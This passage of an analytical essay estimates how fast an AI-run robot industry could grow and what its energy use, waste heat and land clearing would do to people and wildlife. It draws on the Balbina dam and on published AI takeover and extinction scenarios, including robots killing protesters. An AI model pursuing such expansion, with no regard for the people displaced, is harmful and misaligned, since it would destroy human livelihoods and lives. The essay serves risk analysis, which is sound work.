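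The 2 per cent figure is shaky because Jones and Tonetti obtained it with ChatGPT's help and call their results very preliminary. Past automation is also a weak guide to an AI that could learn any job. But Jones and Tonetti's general point applies to robot factories as much as to offices, because a production line stops if one necessary task goes undone.

Binder replies that workers released from automated tasks can do the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. With yearly doubling, that would take a little over four years, and he expects machines to master the last tasks by then. The argument works best if the remaining tasks are easy to learn. Even a large number of former lorry drivers, for example, wouldn't be much help at first in repairing the machines that make advanced chips.

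For now, far more than one task in 20 needs people. Binder wrote in August 2026 that robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Language models can control robot arms and drones, at least by deciding what they do next. These abilities are useful but far short of running a smelter or installing a power line without help. Binder also says that current AI systems are not close to doing all the work people can do, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. He is arguing that fast growth is possible, so he has no reason to understate what robots can do.

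Price is less of an obstacle. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working day and night in place of workers who cost $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The economy would take longer than that to double, because the mines, power stations and factories would have to double too. Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4 per cent of output in the fast-growing economy he models. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects, the doubling time with present working hours would rise only from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

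### Would growth speed up?

Manufacturers usually become more efficient as they make more of something. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production has to double before the cost halves. It takes about three doublings for the economy as a whole, between two and ten for energy industries, and only 0.2 for computer chips. They expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles.

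Suppose the stock doubles every year at first, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first eightfold increase takes three years, the next takes 18 months, and the one after that takes nine months. Taken literally, this pattern would make the stock infinite within six years. Physical limits would prevent that, and Davidson and Hadshar use biology to guess the fastest possible pace. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks under good conditions, and fruit flies in days.

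The first few steps are doubtful too. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applies his growth calculation to American tables going back to 1947 and finds that the rate at which industry could copy itself, assuming free labour, has more than halved since then. Manufacturers learned a great deal over that period and made many goods cheaper, but largely by replacing workers with more machinery. Falling prices are therefore not good evidence that the machines that make the goods can multiply faster.

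If robot labour were cheap, engineers could favour designs that need more labour and less equipment. A steel mill from 1947 employed far more people than a modern one but needed less equipment per tonne of steel, so it could suit an economy with plenty of robots but too few other machines. Offices, canteens and driver's cabs would be unnecessary. Binder estimates that combining old methods with shorter-lived equipment and better management could give doubling times of four to eight months, without any new technology beyond the AI and robots. He calls this a "grab bag" of uncertain effects, and the estimate relies on the fastest construction times anyone has achieved, so it is better read as a possibility than as a forecast.

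### What this requires of matter

Automated industry would need enough of certain inputs, such as iron ore, copper ore, sand and energy, and the right machine for each step. A blast furnace can't make steel out of granite, and people's bodies aren't a useful input either. The industry could grow even if it were inefficient, as copper mining does while discarding 99.5 per cent of the rock it processes, but the waste makes growth more destructive. Producing the world's roughly 23 million tonnes of copper a year means processing about 4.6 billion tonnes of rock. Producing eight times as much would mean processing about 37 billion tonnes, and more if the ore got poorer.

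Conversion can also be slow. Suppose an automated plant, with the mines and workshops that supply it, takes two years to turn ore into a second plant, while an imaginary device assembles ten plants a year from any rubble but can't copy itself or make plants that copy themselves. After ten years the device has made 100 plants and the slow industry has grown from one plant to 32. After 20 years the totals are 200 and 1,024. If half of everything the slow industry made were scrap, it would double about every four years and reach 1,024 plants in 40 years. Waste heat would eventually limit either process.

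Automated factories can multiply, however slowly, only if they produce more than enough to replace themselves before they wear out. A set of factories that lasted ten years and took 15 years to copy itself would shrink, even with unlimited high-grade ore.

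## Energy: sunlight, fuel and waste heat

Factories need different materials for different products, but every step of production takes energy. The same electricity supply can heat a furnace, move a crane and run a processor, whereas copper can't replace the silicon in a chip. Electricity comes closer than any other physical resource to being usable for everything, so an agent with almost any physical project could use more of it.

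Machines change the form of energy without destroying it, and after a few steps nearly all of it has become heat at about the temperature of the surroundings, which can do very little useful work. A growing industry therefore has to keep finding more energy and getting rid of the heat. Finding the energy may take land or fuel that people depend on, and the discarded heat warms the planet.

### Electricity and heat

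Electric motors turn 80 to 90 per cent of the electricity they receive into motion, according to the physicist Tom Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*. An electric heater turns practically all of it into heat. Going from heat back to electricity is much harder, because an engine can extract work from heat only as the heat flows from something hot to something cooler. The Carnot limit gives the largest fraction of the heat that any such engine could turn into work:

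*η* = 1 − *T*<sub>C</sub> / *T*<sub>H</sub>

Here *T*<sub>H</sub> is the temperature of the hot source and *T*<sub>C</sub> that of the surroundings, both in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). If a power station makes steam at 800 K (527 °C) and the air outside is at 288 K (15 °C), the limit is 1 − 288/800, or 64 per cent. If the station had only warm water at 45 °C, the limit would be about 9 per cent.

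Real engines do worse than the limit. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* reports that burning fossil fuels loses roughly two-thirds of their energy. For an agent that wants electricity, the energy in coal or wood is therefore worth about a third as much as the same amount of electrical energy.

### Burning the biosphere

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also find it implausible that an indifferent agent would use more resources taking Earth's living things for their energy than it would gain. They note that a square metre of land receives about 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 10<sup>8</sup> joules of chemical energy in living matter.

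Both figures come from *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas 2000), which estimates how fast self-copying nanorobots could consume the biosphere. They don't depend on nanorobots. Freitas assumes about 10 kilograms of living matter per square metre of land, with 10<sup>7</sup> joules of recoverable energy per kilogram. His sunlight figure is for visible light over an eight-hour day under a clear sky, so it is only a rough guide to what a solar panel would receive.

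These numbers weaken the case for using living matter as fuel. Everything growing on an average plot holds as much energy as ten days of sunlight there. The comparison changes little if the agent wants electricity. If solar panels on the plot convert 20 per cent of the sunlight and a power station converts a third of the fuel's energy, burning the plants yields as much electricity as about 17 days of solar power. The panels keep running after that, and by the end of a year they have produced about 22 times as much electricity as burning the plants did.

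Freitas estimates that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10<sup>23</sup> joules. That would supply the world's current energy use for about 170 years, but an economy a thousand times larger would use it up in two months. Coal is a better store of fuel because it lies in concentrated seams and, by Freitas's estimates, the world's coal, including undiscovered deposits, contains roughly ten to twenty times as much carbon as all living things.

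An agent with ordinary machines would gain almost nothing by using people as fuel. At 10<sup>7</sup> joules per kilogram, a 70-kilogram person contains as much energy as one square metre of ground receives from sunlight in ten weeks.

The land is therefore a much stronger motive for seizure than the living matter on it. Taking the land would still destroy that living matter, because machines would have to clear a forest before they could cover the ground with solar panels, with the timber as a small additional gain.

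Molecular nanotechnology would make living matter a somewhat more attractive resource. Freitas's nanorobots consist largely of carbon, so plants and animals would supply both their material and their energy. He excludes ordinary rock because it contains far too little energy to power them. He also finds that heat would limit how fast they could consume the biosphere. If building each kilogram of nanorobots released 100 million joules, they would need about 20 months to do so without warming the planet by more than about 4 °C.

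Benson-Tilsen and Soares also make an argument that doesn't depend on how much energy living things contain. Solar panels in the asteroid belt might be a richer source, they argue, but an agent could use those and still strip the Earth. It would have reason to leave the Earth alone only if stripping it would take more resources than it yields. They are right about an agent with machinery to spare, but a young robot industry with better uses for its machines would probably start with the sunniest empty land and leave the rainforest for later.

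### How hot the planet would get

World energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025 (an exajoule is 10<sup>18</sup> joules), according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. That is an average of about 19 terawatts, or 19 trillion joules a second. Rounded up to 20 terawatts and spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, it comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam (2024) get the same result in *Waste Heat and Habitability* from figures for 2022. Murphy gives 0.1 watts per square metre for 2000 because he divides by the area of the disc that the Earth presents to the Sun, which is a quarter of its surface area.

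For now this waste heat is a minor problem. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air have a warming effect of about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. But an economy powered by fission or fusion would still release heat, even if it emitted no greenhouse gases.

The planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and a warmer surface radiates more. Balbi and Lingam use this balance to estimate the warming:

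Δ*T* = *T*<sub>0</sub> × [(1 + *Q* / *q*)<sup>1/4</sup> − 1]

*T*<sub>0</sub> is the present average temperature of 288 K, *Q* is the added heat and *q* is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre. The formula has an exponent because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. Balbi and Lingam also collect estimates of how much warming would be dangerous, and the last column shows them.

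| Energy use compared with today | Heat (watts per m²) | Warming before feedbacks | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 °C | negligible |
| 100 | 3.9 | 1.2 °C | similar to doubled carbon dioxide |
| 500 | 20 | 6 °C | worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 1,000 | 39 | 11 °C | heat stress across many species |
| 1,100 | 43 | 12 °C | large regions too hot for people |
| 4,400 | 172 | 42 °C | the planet begins to lose its oceans |

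These temperatures are probably too low because they leave out feedbacks. Warm air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. For doubled carbon dioxide, climate scientists expect such feedbacks to raise the warming from about 1.2 °C to about 3 °C. If feedbacks amplified the warming from waste heat by a similar factor, an economy a hundred times the present size would cause a serious climate problem, and people would be in danger well before it reached a thousand times the present size.

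Freitas (1999) reached a similar limit in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* by asking how many nanorobots the Earth could support. He settled on a ceiling of about 10<sup>15</sup> watts, or 50 times present energy use, and mentions speculation by climatologists that twice as much might melt the polar ice caps. The same ceiling would apply to steelworks and data centres, since a given amount of heat warms the atmosphere equally whichever machine releases it.

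How soon any of this could happen depends on how quickly energy supply doubles. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would take around 410 years at 2025's growth rate of 1.7 per cent, or 20 years if supply doubled every two years. Some researchers expect automated factories to double every year. At that rate the increase would take ten years, although the whole economy would probably start more slowly.

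Today's AI industry is far below this scale. Data centres used about 2.4 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, some 20 per cent more than the year before, according to taz's *Bericht zum globalen Energieverbrauch*. That is an average of roughly 0.09 terawatts, compared with 20,000 terawatts at the thousandfold level. At 20 per cent growth a year, data centres would take almost 70 years to reach that level.

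The oceans would also delay the warming. At the thousandfold level, heating all their water by 1 °C would take about nine years, even if none of the added heat escaped. But the delay would be much shorter at the surface, where people live, because the top 100 metres could warm by 1 °C in about three months.

### Which power sources add heat

A nuclear station that turns a third of its heat into electricity produces three joules of heat for every joule of electricity it supplies. Two escape at the station, and the third becomes heat again wherever the customer uses the electricity. Fossil fuels and fusion add heat in the same way, because the energy would otherwise have stayed in the fuel.

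Solar panels on the ground mostly redirect energy that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. They add heat only if they are darker than the surface they cover. Suppose a field receives an average of 180 watts of sunlight per square metre and reflects 20 per cent of it, while a panel reflects 10 per cent. The panel absorbs an extra 18 watts per square metre. If it turns 20 per cent of the sunlight into electricity, it supplies 36 watts, so it adds half a joule of heat for each joule of electricity. That is a sixth of what the nuclear station adds. The panel would add more heat on pale desert sand and might add none on dark forest.

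Balbi and Lingam calculate an extreme case in which perfectly black panels absorb all the sunlight that the Earth now reflects. By their formula, this would warm the planet by about 27 °C. Real panels on the ground would cause far less warming, because clouds reflect most of that sunlight before it could reach them.

The large temperature rises therefore depend on a fuel that could last. All the coal in Freitas's estimate would run an economy a thousand times as large for a year at most, and the carbon dioxide would do far more damage than the direct heat. Known uranium reserves would last only days in reactors of the present type. Reactors that use uranium more completely could run for centuries on the small amounts dissolved in seawater. Fusion could run for millions of years on deuterium, a form of hydrogen also found in seawater, but nobody has built a commercial fusion power station.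 A waste-heat catastrophe would require energy technology that is either new or far more developed than today's, but not machines that rearrange atoms.

### How long solar power could keep doubling

An AI that relied on solar panels would run out of space before it overheated the planet. At 36 watts of electricity per square metre, supplying 20 terawatts would take about 560,000 square kilometres. That is slightly more than the area of mainland France, and about 0.4 per cent of the world's land. Each doubling of energy supply doubles the area:

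| Doublings from today | Energy supply (terawatts) | Share of all land |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 320 | 6% |
| 6 | 1,280 | 24% |
| 7 | 2,560 | 48% |
| 8 | 5,120 | 95% |

If supply doubled every two years, the panels would cover almost all land after 16 years, with about half of it covered in the last two. After 12 years, three-quarters of the world's land would still be free, so anyone who judged the danger by how much free land remained would notice it very late.

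The figure of 36 watts is an assumption, but changing it makes little difference to the date. Panels twice as efficient would allow one more doubling. Replacing fuels with electricity might allow another, since much of the 20 terawatts is heat that engines waste. Floating panels on all the oceans would add less than two. But real solar farms would produce less, because they need gaps and access roads and panels work badly on steep or polar land. With doubling every one or two years, all these corrections together move the date by a few years. For comparison, Murphy (2011), in *Galactic-scale energy*, calculated that human energy demand growing at 2.3 per cent a year would within centuries exceed all that solar power on land could supply.

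If the field in the earlier example is typical, panels covering all the land would warm the planet by about 1.5 °C before feedbacks. Nuclear stations producing the same electricity would warm it by about 9 °C. Solar power therefore threatens people mainly by taking their land, whereas nuclear or fusion power could make the land too hot to live on without occupying most of it.

An agent would put solar panels on the best sites first, and could stop after covering 6 per cent of the land or 95, depending on how much use it had for more electricity.

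### Power stations that heat the oceans

One of the dangers Yudkowsky and Soares describe in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that waste heat from an AI's power stations heats the oceans. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises their story of an AI takeover, in which the AI invents microscopic self-copying factories that manipulate atoms, covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and sends probes into space.

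Nanotechnology comes before the heating in this story, but the heating doesn't depend on it. A power station that robots built from steel and concrete would warm the sea just as one built by microscopic factories would.

Boiling the oceans would take much more energy than making the land uninhabitable. In Murphy's version of the heat balance, the average surface temperature reaches the boiling point of water when energy use is roughly 13,000 times today's level, or between 13 and 14 doublings. People would be in mortal danger at about a tenth of that energy use. Since everyone would die before the oceans boiled, describing the threat as boiling oceans makes the argument sound less plausible than it is.

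Kraus doubts that an AI would get that far. He thinks that inventing microscopic self-copying factories might be hard even for a system somewhat more intelligent than people, and that billions of humans and other AI systems would try to stop it. If ordinary factories could do the building, the difficulty of the invention would matter less, but resistance would matter more, because thousands of large power stations would take years to build in full view, and each would need cooling water, cables and a site.

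### Efficiency

Better machines do the same work with less energy. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025) describes a long dispute over how far this can go, in which natural scientists tend to stress finite resources and economists tend to stress productivity and substitution. There is some historical evidence for both views. Since the first edition of the Energy Institute's review in the early 1950s, the world economy has grown fourteenfold and energy use sixfold, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*, so each joule now supports more than twice as much economic output. In 2025 efficiency improved by 2 per cent, but energy demand still rose, according to Down To Earth's *Global energy demand rises 1.7 per cent in 2025*.

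Physical limits also leave less room for efficiency gains than in the past. An electric motor that is 90 per cent efficient can't become twice as efficient. LED lamps are ten times as efficient as old-fashioned bulbs, but Murphy puts them within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. He expects most applications to improve by much less than a factor of ten. An industry that doubled in size every two years would cancel even a tenfold saving in less than seven years, because growing tenfold takes only 3.3 doublings.

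Computing may be an exception, because processors are still far from the known physical limits. But an AI calculating digits of pi wouldn't necessarily use less electricity after its chips improved. It would get more digits from each joule and have as much reason as before to calculate more. Greater efficiency would reduce its energy use only if it had a fixed amount of work to do.

### Demand that levels off

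Murphy doesn't believe waste heat will ever become a serious problem for the human economy. He calculates that if energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, the Earth's surface would reach boiling point in just over 400 years, but he offers this to show how absurd it is to assume that growth will continue. He expects energy use to peak much sooner, perhaps within decades, as population growth slows and fossil fuels run down.

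Balbi and Lingam likewise treat permanent growth as only one possibility. They find that a civilisation whose energy use kept growing by about 1 per cent a year would make its planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. It could avoid this by levelling off its energy use or moving it into space.

Murphy's reasons for expecting a peak are mostly about people, so they apply less well to a robot industry. Such an industry could grow without a growing human population, and an AI that had perfected fusion wouldn't need oil. It might still stop expanding because it had achieved its goals, or because more power stations were no longer worth building.

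Waste heat might also give an AI a reason to stop, because warming could damage its own factories. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* models an economy in which warming damages production, and finds that growth can continue in the long run only if something is done about the heat. But warming might harm factories much less than it harms people. If the air warmed by 12 °C, the Carnot limit of the power station with steam at 800 K would fall from 64 per cent to 62.5. An indifferent agent would lose about one-fortieth of its electricity, while large parts of the world became too hot for human beings. Its processors would also be harder to cool, but hardware can operate at temperatures that would kill a person within hours.

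### Moving industry into space

In space, an AI could collect sunlight without interruption from night or weather and radiate its waste heat without warming Earth's atmosphere. Freitas concludes in *Nanomedicine* that only expansion into space could get around the Earth's heat limit while preserving its ecology. If building in space were also cheaper, an AI indifferent to people might still move the industries that produce the most heat there.

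But the early doublings would have to happen on Earth, because the mines, factories and launch sites are here. With a two-year doubling time, the AI's industry would have about 20 years to shift most of its growth off the planet before it reached the thousandfold level. An AI in a hurry might build more on Earth first so that it could launch more later. Power stations in space would also protect the climate only if their electricity was used there, because energy beamed to factories on Earth would end up as heat here. In a 2023 essay, Soares took up the separate dispute over whether an AI that could leave would spare the Earth.

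An AI that stayed on Earth could try to cool the planet instead. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the atmosphere and giant sunshades in space. To offset the heat from an economy that used a thousand times as much energy as today's, these would have to block about a sixth of the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs. This wouldn't affect the AI's fusion stations, but crops and forests would get less light.

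## Land: how human industry displaced other species

People have already done to other animals much of what an expanding AI industry might do to people. Human industry is the only one known to have spread over most of a planet, and it did so without the speed or precision of molecular nanotechnology. Farmers cleared land with fire, axes and ploughs, over thousands of years and with a great deal of labour. Few of them wanted to harm the animals that lived there, but the animals lost their habitat as a side effect.

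### How much land people have taken

The standard assessment is *The global assessment report on biodiversity and ecosystem services* (2019) by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that advises governments on biodiversity. The report drew on more than 15,000 scientific publications. IPBES estimates that people have significantly altered three-quarters of the land environment and about two-thirds of the marine environment, and that crops and livestock take up more than a third of the world's land surface and nearly 75 per cent of its freshwater resources. The share of land used for farming is the better measure of how much habitat people have converted, because a forest that loggers have thinned counts as altered but may still have most of its animals.

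Farming began more than 10,000 years ago, but most of the expansion is far more recent. Knowles (2019), summarising the assessment for the World Economic Forum, reports that urban areas had doubled in size since 1992. Resource extraction nearly doubled between 1980 and 2019, to about 60 billion tons a year. Automated factories are forecast to double in one to a few years.

*Tropical Land‐Use Change Disrupts Zeta‐Diversity Across Taxa* puts the worldwide loss of tree cover between 2001 and 2023 at 488 million hectares, or 12 per cent, though some of that will grow back after logging or fire. In some places people have converted nearly all of a habitat. The Swiss canton of Zürich lost 90 per cent of its wetlands in 150 years, according to Jamin, Peintinger and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence for a possible extinction debt in Swiss wetland specialist plants*.

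The 2019 assessment's warning that a million species could disappear within decades is a projection. To measure the damage people have already done, Keck, Peller and colleagues (2025), in *The global human impact on biodiversity*, collected 2,133 studies that compared sites under human pressure with similar sites that were not. In the 1,139 comparisons that counted species, the affected sites had about 17 per cent fewer on average (margin of error 7 to 25 per cent). Pollution and habitat change did the most harm, and large organisms suffered more than small ones. The mix of species also changed markedly. More than 95 per cent of the studies had no data from before the disturbance, so some of the differences between sites may predate the human activity.

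The 17 per cent loss is an average over many kinds of pressure, from lightly polluted streams to ploughed-up grassland, so it may hide much larger losses in some places. Local counts can also miss regional losses. Socolar, Mills and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of tropical research in *Tropical biodiversity loss from land-use change is severely underestimated by local-scale assessments*. If each of ten valleys has its own species of frog and farming replaces all ten with the same common one, a survey of any single valley will find no change in the number of frog species.

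### A flooded valley in the Amazon

The Balbina dam in Brazil is an example of this kind of destruction. The government's power company built it on the Uatumã River to supply electricity to the city of Manaus. Construction began in 1981, two years late, and the cost roughly doubled from an initial estimate of $383 million. Writing as the reservoir was filling, the ecologist Philip Fearnside expected an average output of only 112 megawatts, because the land is flat and the river is small (*Brazil's Balbina Dam*, 1989).

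The company first expected the reservoir to cover 1,240 square kilometres and later raised the figure to 2,360, but it flooded 3,129 square kilometres of untouched forest, according to *Widespread Forest Vertebrate Extinctions Induced by a Mega Hydroelectric Dam* (Benchimol and Peres, 2015). The dam destroyed so much habitat partly because it produced so little power for its area. At 112 megawatts, it produced about 0.036 watts per square metre of flooded forest. The solar panels in the earlier example produce 36 watts per square metre, a thousand times as much, so about three square kilometres of them could have generated the same electricity.

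The project used almost none of the forest's matter. The company cleared 50 square kilometres, about 2 per cent of the planned reservoir, and left the other trees to die in the water. *Life history induces markedly divergent insect responses to habitat loss* describes dead trunks that still rise above the surface decades later. Freitas's average for living matter on land implies that burning the flooded vegetation in power stations would have produced as much electricity as the dam does in about 30 years, and rainforest is denser than average. The company evidently didn't think the wood was worth collecting, even though Fearnside expected the rotting vegetation to make the water acidic and corrode the turbines, at a cost of about $4 million a year.

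The company wanted the valley for its shape and the river's drop in height. The trees and animals were in the way, and the company would have flooded the valley even if their atoms had been useless.

The flooding turned the hilltops into 3,546 islands. Twenty-six years later, Benchimol and Peres searched 37 of them and three mainland forest sites for 35 species of mammals, large birds and tortoises. They walked more than 1,100 kilometres, looked for tracks and burrows, and set up automatic cameras. Each mainland site had 34 of the species. The islands had between 0 and 33, and forest area alone accounted for 91 per cent of the variation among them. Fire reduced the number further on islands smaller than ten hectares, where severely burned islands kept an average of 1.6 species, compared with 6.4 on unburned ones.

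From this pattern, Benchimol and Peres estimate that about 70 per cent of the animal populations on all the islands have disappeared. Only 25 islands, those larger than 475 hectares, still have at least four-fifths of the species. The 70 per cent figure assumes that every species once lived at every site. That can't be quite right, because the smallest islands are less than a third the size of a football pitch and could never have supported a tapir population. On the 37 islands they searched, they estimate a loss of 42 per cent. None of these species vanished from the region, since every species they found on the mainland also survived on at least one island.

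### The species-area relation

Ecologists have long known that larger areas contain more species, but that doubling the area doesn't double the number. They usually describe this with the formula

*S* = *cA*<sup>*z*</sup>,

where *S* is the number of species, *A* is the area, *c* depends on the region and the kind of organism, and *z* measures how quickly the number of species rises with area. If people convert an area *a* of the original habitat, the formula predicts that the fraction of species lost will be

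1 − ((*A* − *a*) / *A*)<sup>*z*</sup>.

A common value for *z* is 0.25. If half the habitat remains, the share of species that survive is 0.5<sup>0.25</sup>, or about 84 per cent, and the other 16 per cent eventually die out. The value for the Balbina islands was higher, at 0.286, probably because land animals have trouble crossing open water.

| Habitat lost | Species lost if *z* = 0.25 | Species lost if *z* = 0.286 |
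|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 18% |
| 75% | 29% | 33% |
| 90% | 44% | 48% |
| 99% | 68% | 73% |

Most of the species disappear late, when little of the habitat is left. Converting the first half of a habitat removes about a sixth of its species, and the last 1 per cent still supports almost a third of the original number.

The formula has several known errors. *Improving extinction projections across scales and habitats using the countryside species-area relationship* notes that its predictions often don't match recorded extinctions. One reason is that it treats converted land as useless to every species, although many birds live on farms. The prediction also depends on how much area is counted as the total. *Application of fundamental equations to species−area theory* gives an example in which people destroy 9 units of area out of 100. The formula predicts a loss of 2.3 per cent of species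 if all 100 units are counted, 4.9 per cent if only 49 are counted, and 100 per cent if only the 9 destroyed units are counted.

Running the formula backwards is also a problem because you can find a species by searching only part of its range, but to remove it by clearing land alone you have to clear the whole range. But counting a species as lost only when its entire range has gone tends to give too low a figure, because populations often collapse before that. Takashina and Kusumoto (2026), in *Species Extinction Curves Under Emergent Spatiotemporal Land‐Use Processes*, simulated farms and towns spreading across a landscape and used this stricter count to measure losses. When conversion started in many scattered places, fewer species disappeared at first than when it spread from a single point, but the later losses were sharper. Protecting the richest remaining areas early could prevent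 many of those later losses.

Finally, the formula does not predict when species will go extinct. Species can survive for a long time in a habitat too small to support them, and ecologists call the losses still to come an extinction debt. *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups* (Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues, 2016) found that the time for half of these losses to occur rises with roughly the square root of the number of individuals each species had before the habitat loss, so four times as many individuals would roughly double that time. Some debts may be more than a century old. *Half-millennium evidence suggests that extinction debts of global vertebrates started in the Second Industrial Revolution* presents evidence that vertebrate debts began during the rapid industrial growth of the late nineteenth century.

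This delay makes slow conversion look safer than it is. A survey soon after the Balbina valley flooded would have found animals on many islands where they later died out.

### How far the comparison reaches people

The formula predicts how many species would disappear if machines took half the land, not what share of humanity would die. Humans are a single species that lives in almost every climate. A species that widespread would usually be among the last to go extinct, though hundreds of millions of its members might die long before that.

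The comparison is strongest on motive. The builders of the Balbina dam wanted electricity and weren't trying to get rid of tapirs, but the tapirs' interests had too little influence on the decision to stop them. Balbina also shows that a habitat can fail when a single condition is lost. Mongabay's *Endemic fish wiped out in Brazilian Amazon hydroelectric dam area, study finds* (2025) describes river fish that disappeared from the area. They had far more water than before, but it no longer flowed fast or carried plenty of oxygen.

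Unlike tapirs, people can see a dam coming, move elsewhere, store food, grow crops, go to court or fight. The reservoir at Balbina threatened two villages that were home to 107 of the Waimiri-Atroari, an Indigenous people who by then numbered only 374. Government agents took their leaders to visit another people whose land a dam had already flooded. The leaders saw what to expect, and the Waimiri-Atroari built two new villages elsewhere on their territory. They had room to move because the reservoir took only 1.3 per cent of the proposed reserve. They still lost fishing grounds, and the dam stopped the turtles whose eggs were a staple of their diet from swimming upriver.

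The earlier history of the Waimiri-Atroari is much less reassuring about whether resistance works. Estimates collected by Fearnside put their population at about 6,000 in 1905 and 3,500 in 1973. Over the next 13 years, while the government was building a highway through their land, measles and armed attacks reduced their number to 374. These are rough estimates by different people, but the population certainly collapsed. The Waimiri-Atroari had planned, organised and fought back for over a century, but this was not enough against opponents with better weapons and the support of the state. Their history is closer evidence than the fate of the tapirs for what happens to people who stand in the way of a stronger party, although their attackers were often hostile rather than indifferent.

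Some remnants at Balbina exist because the water couldn't reach them, and an indifferent agent would leave places like that too. But many of the animals there have survived with human help. In 1990 the government created a reserve of about 9,400 square kilometres that includes the forest beside the reservoir and many of the islands. Benchimol and Peres believe that the lack of hunting saved populations of deer, peccaries and tapirs.

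At Tucuruí, an older Amazonian dam, rescuers moved thousands of stranded animals into two protected zones. But *Avian extinctions induced by the oldest Amazonian hydropower mega dam* (Henriques, Dantas and colleagues, 2021) reports that nobody had reported 53 of the area's 479 bird species since the flooding in 1984. Ranchers had also cleared much of the surrounding forest, so the dam may not be responsible for all the losses.

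People build reserves and rescue monkeys because they value wildlife, at least a little. Human expansion is therefore evidence of what happens to other species when the agent displacing them cares about them slightly. An indifferent agent with the same machinery would not make these efforts, so we should expect less wildlife to survive.

Biology supports the same conclusion. People and most land animals need breathable air, temperatures within certain limits and soil that grows plants. By keeping the planet fit for themselves, people have kept much of it fit for other species. Robots could work in air that would poison a person, and an industry staffed by robots would not need soil. On the other hand, people are much better than any animal at changing a plan before it goes ahead, and people, unlike animals, can own shares in a power company.

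### What would fail first

If machines converted the planet only in part, people's needs would not all fail together. Crops would probably go first.

Plants need land, water and mild weather at the same time. Wolfram Schlenker and Michael Roberts found in 2009 that American maize yields rise with temperature up to about 29 °C and fall steeply above that. People can cope with much hotter days if the air is dry enough for sweat to evaporate, so their limits are given as wet-bulb temperatures, the readings of a thermometer wrapped in damp cloth. In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber put the limit of survival at about six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, because the body can no longer lose heat, even in the shade. Later experiments with healthy young volunteers suggest that in humid conditions the body starts to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C. Waste heat could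 push large regions past these human limits, but harvests would suffer well before then.

People need little land just to avoid starving. Aid agencies plan for about 2,100 kilocalories per person a day, which 210 kilograms of maize would provide for a year. A hectare that yields 11 tonnes, as American farms do, could therefore keep about 52 people alive. At that yield, feeding 8.2 billion people would take about 1.6 million square kilometres, or 1 per cent of the world's land. This is a bare minimum, because a diet of only maize would cause deficiency diseases and most of the world's farms yield far less than American ones.

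Machines would therefore have to take almost all the good farmland before it became physically impossible to feed everyone. Famine would begin much sooner, because the remaining food would go to those who could pay for it or who controlled the fields. It could also begin quickly, because the world stores enough grain for roughly four months, and nobody could clear, irrigate and plant new farmland on a large scale in that time.

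A shortage of fresh water would harm people mainly by reducing the food supply. Aid agencies plan for at least 15 litres per person per day for drinking, cooking and washing, while growing a person's food for a day takes 2,000 litres or more. An industry that diverted rivers for cooling could ruin irrigated farms and still leave enough water for people to drink, although it might be too dirty.

Oxygen would last longest. Ordinary air is about 20.9 per cent oxygen, and American workplace rules treat air with less than 19.5 per cent as unsafe. Burning every living thing on Earth would lower the oxygen level by less than 0.2 of a percentage point. The air in a region could still become poisonous much sooner. Rotting plants in the Brokopondo reservoir in Suriname gave off so much hydrogen sulphide that workers there wore masks for over two years.

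### Extinction without an intent to kill

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story in which people starve in almost exactly this way. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician in Toronto, wrote the paper to answer people who ask how AI might cause human extinction. They use "omnicide" for any event that kills all or almost all human beings.

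Critch and Tsimerman's decision tree classifies an omnicide as unintentional if no intent to kill lay behind the deaths. Any other omnicide is classified by who had the intent, using the first category that fits in this order: states, other institutions such as companies, individuals, and AI systems themselves. The tree therefore covers every possible omnicide, but it doesn't show how likely any of them is, and Critch and Tsimerman don't claim to know.

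In the unintentional scenario, humanoid robots become common from 2027. People befriend them, and some countries give them legal rights and let them run for office. By 2030 robots are joining the workforce as legal persons. They soon do nearly all the work and become the main consumers, so most people have no wages and little political influence. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that harms only living things also increases. People protest, and robots kill the violent protesters "as pests". Within a few years of the end of farming, most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects.

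The story's dates already look too early, since robots in 2026 are still learning household and packing jobs, but the story would work as well if it were set 20 years later. It doesn't require molecular nanotechnology, because the machines take the farmland for its sunlight and have no use for the farmers' bodies. Critch and Tsimerman describe AI systems literally harvesting people as building material and fuel only in the scenario where AI intends to kill.

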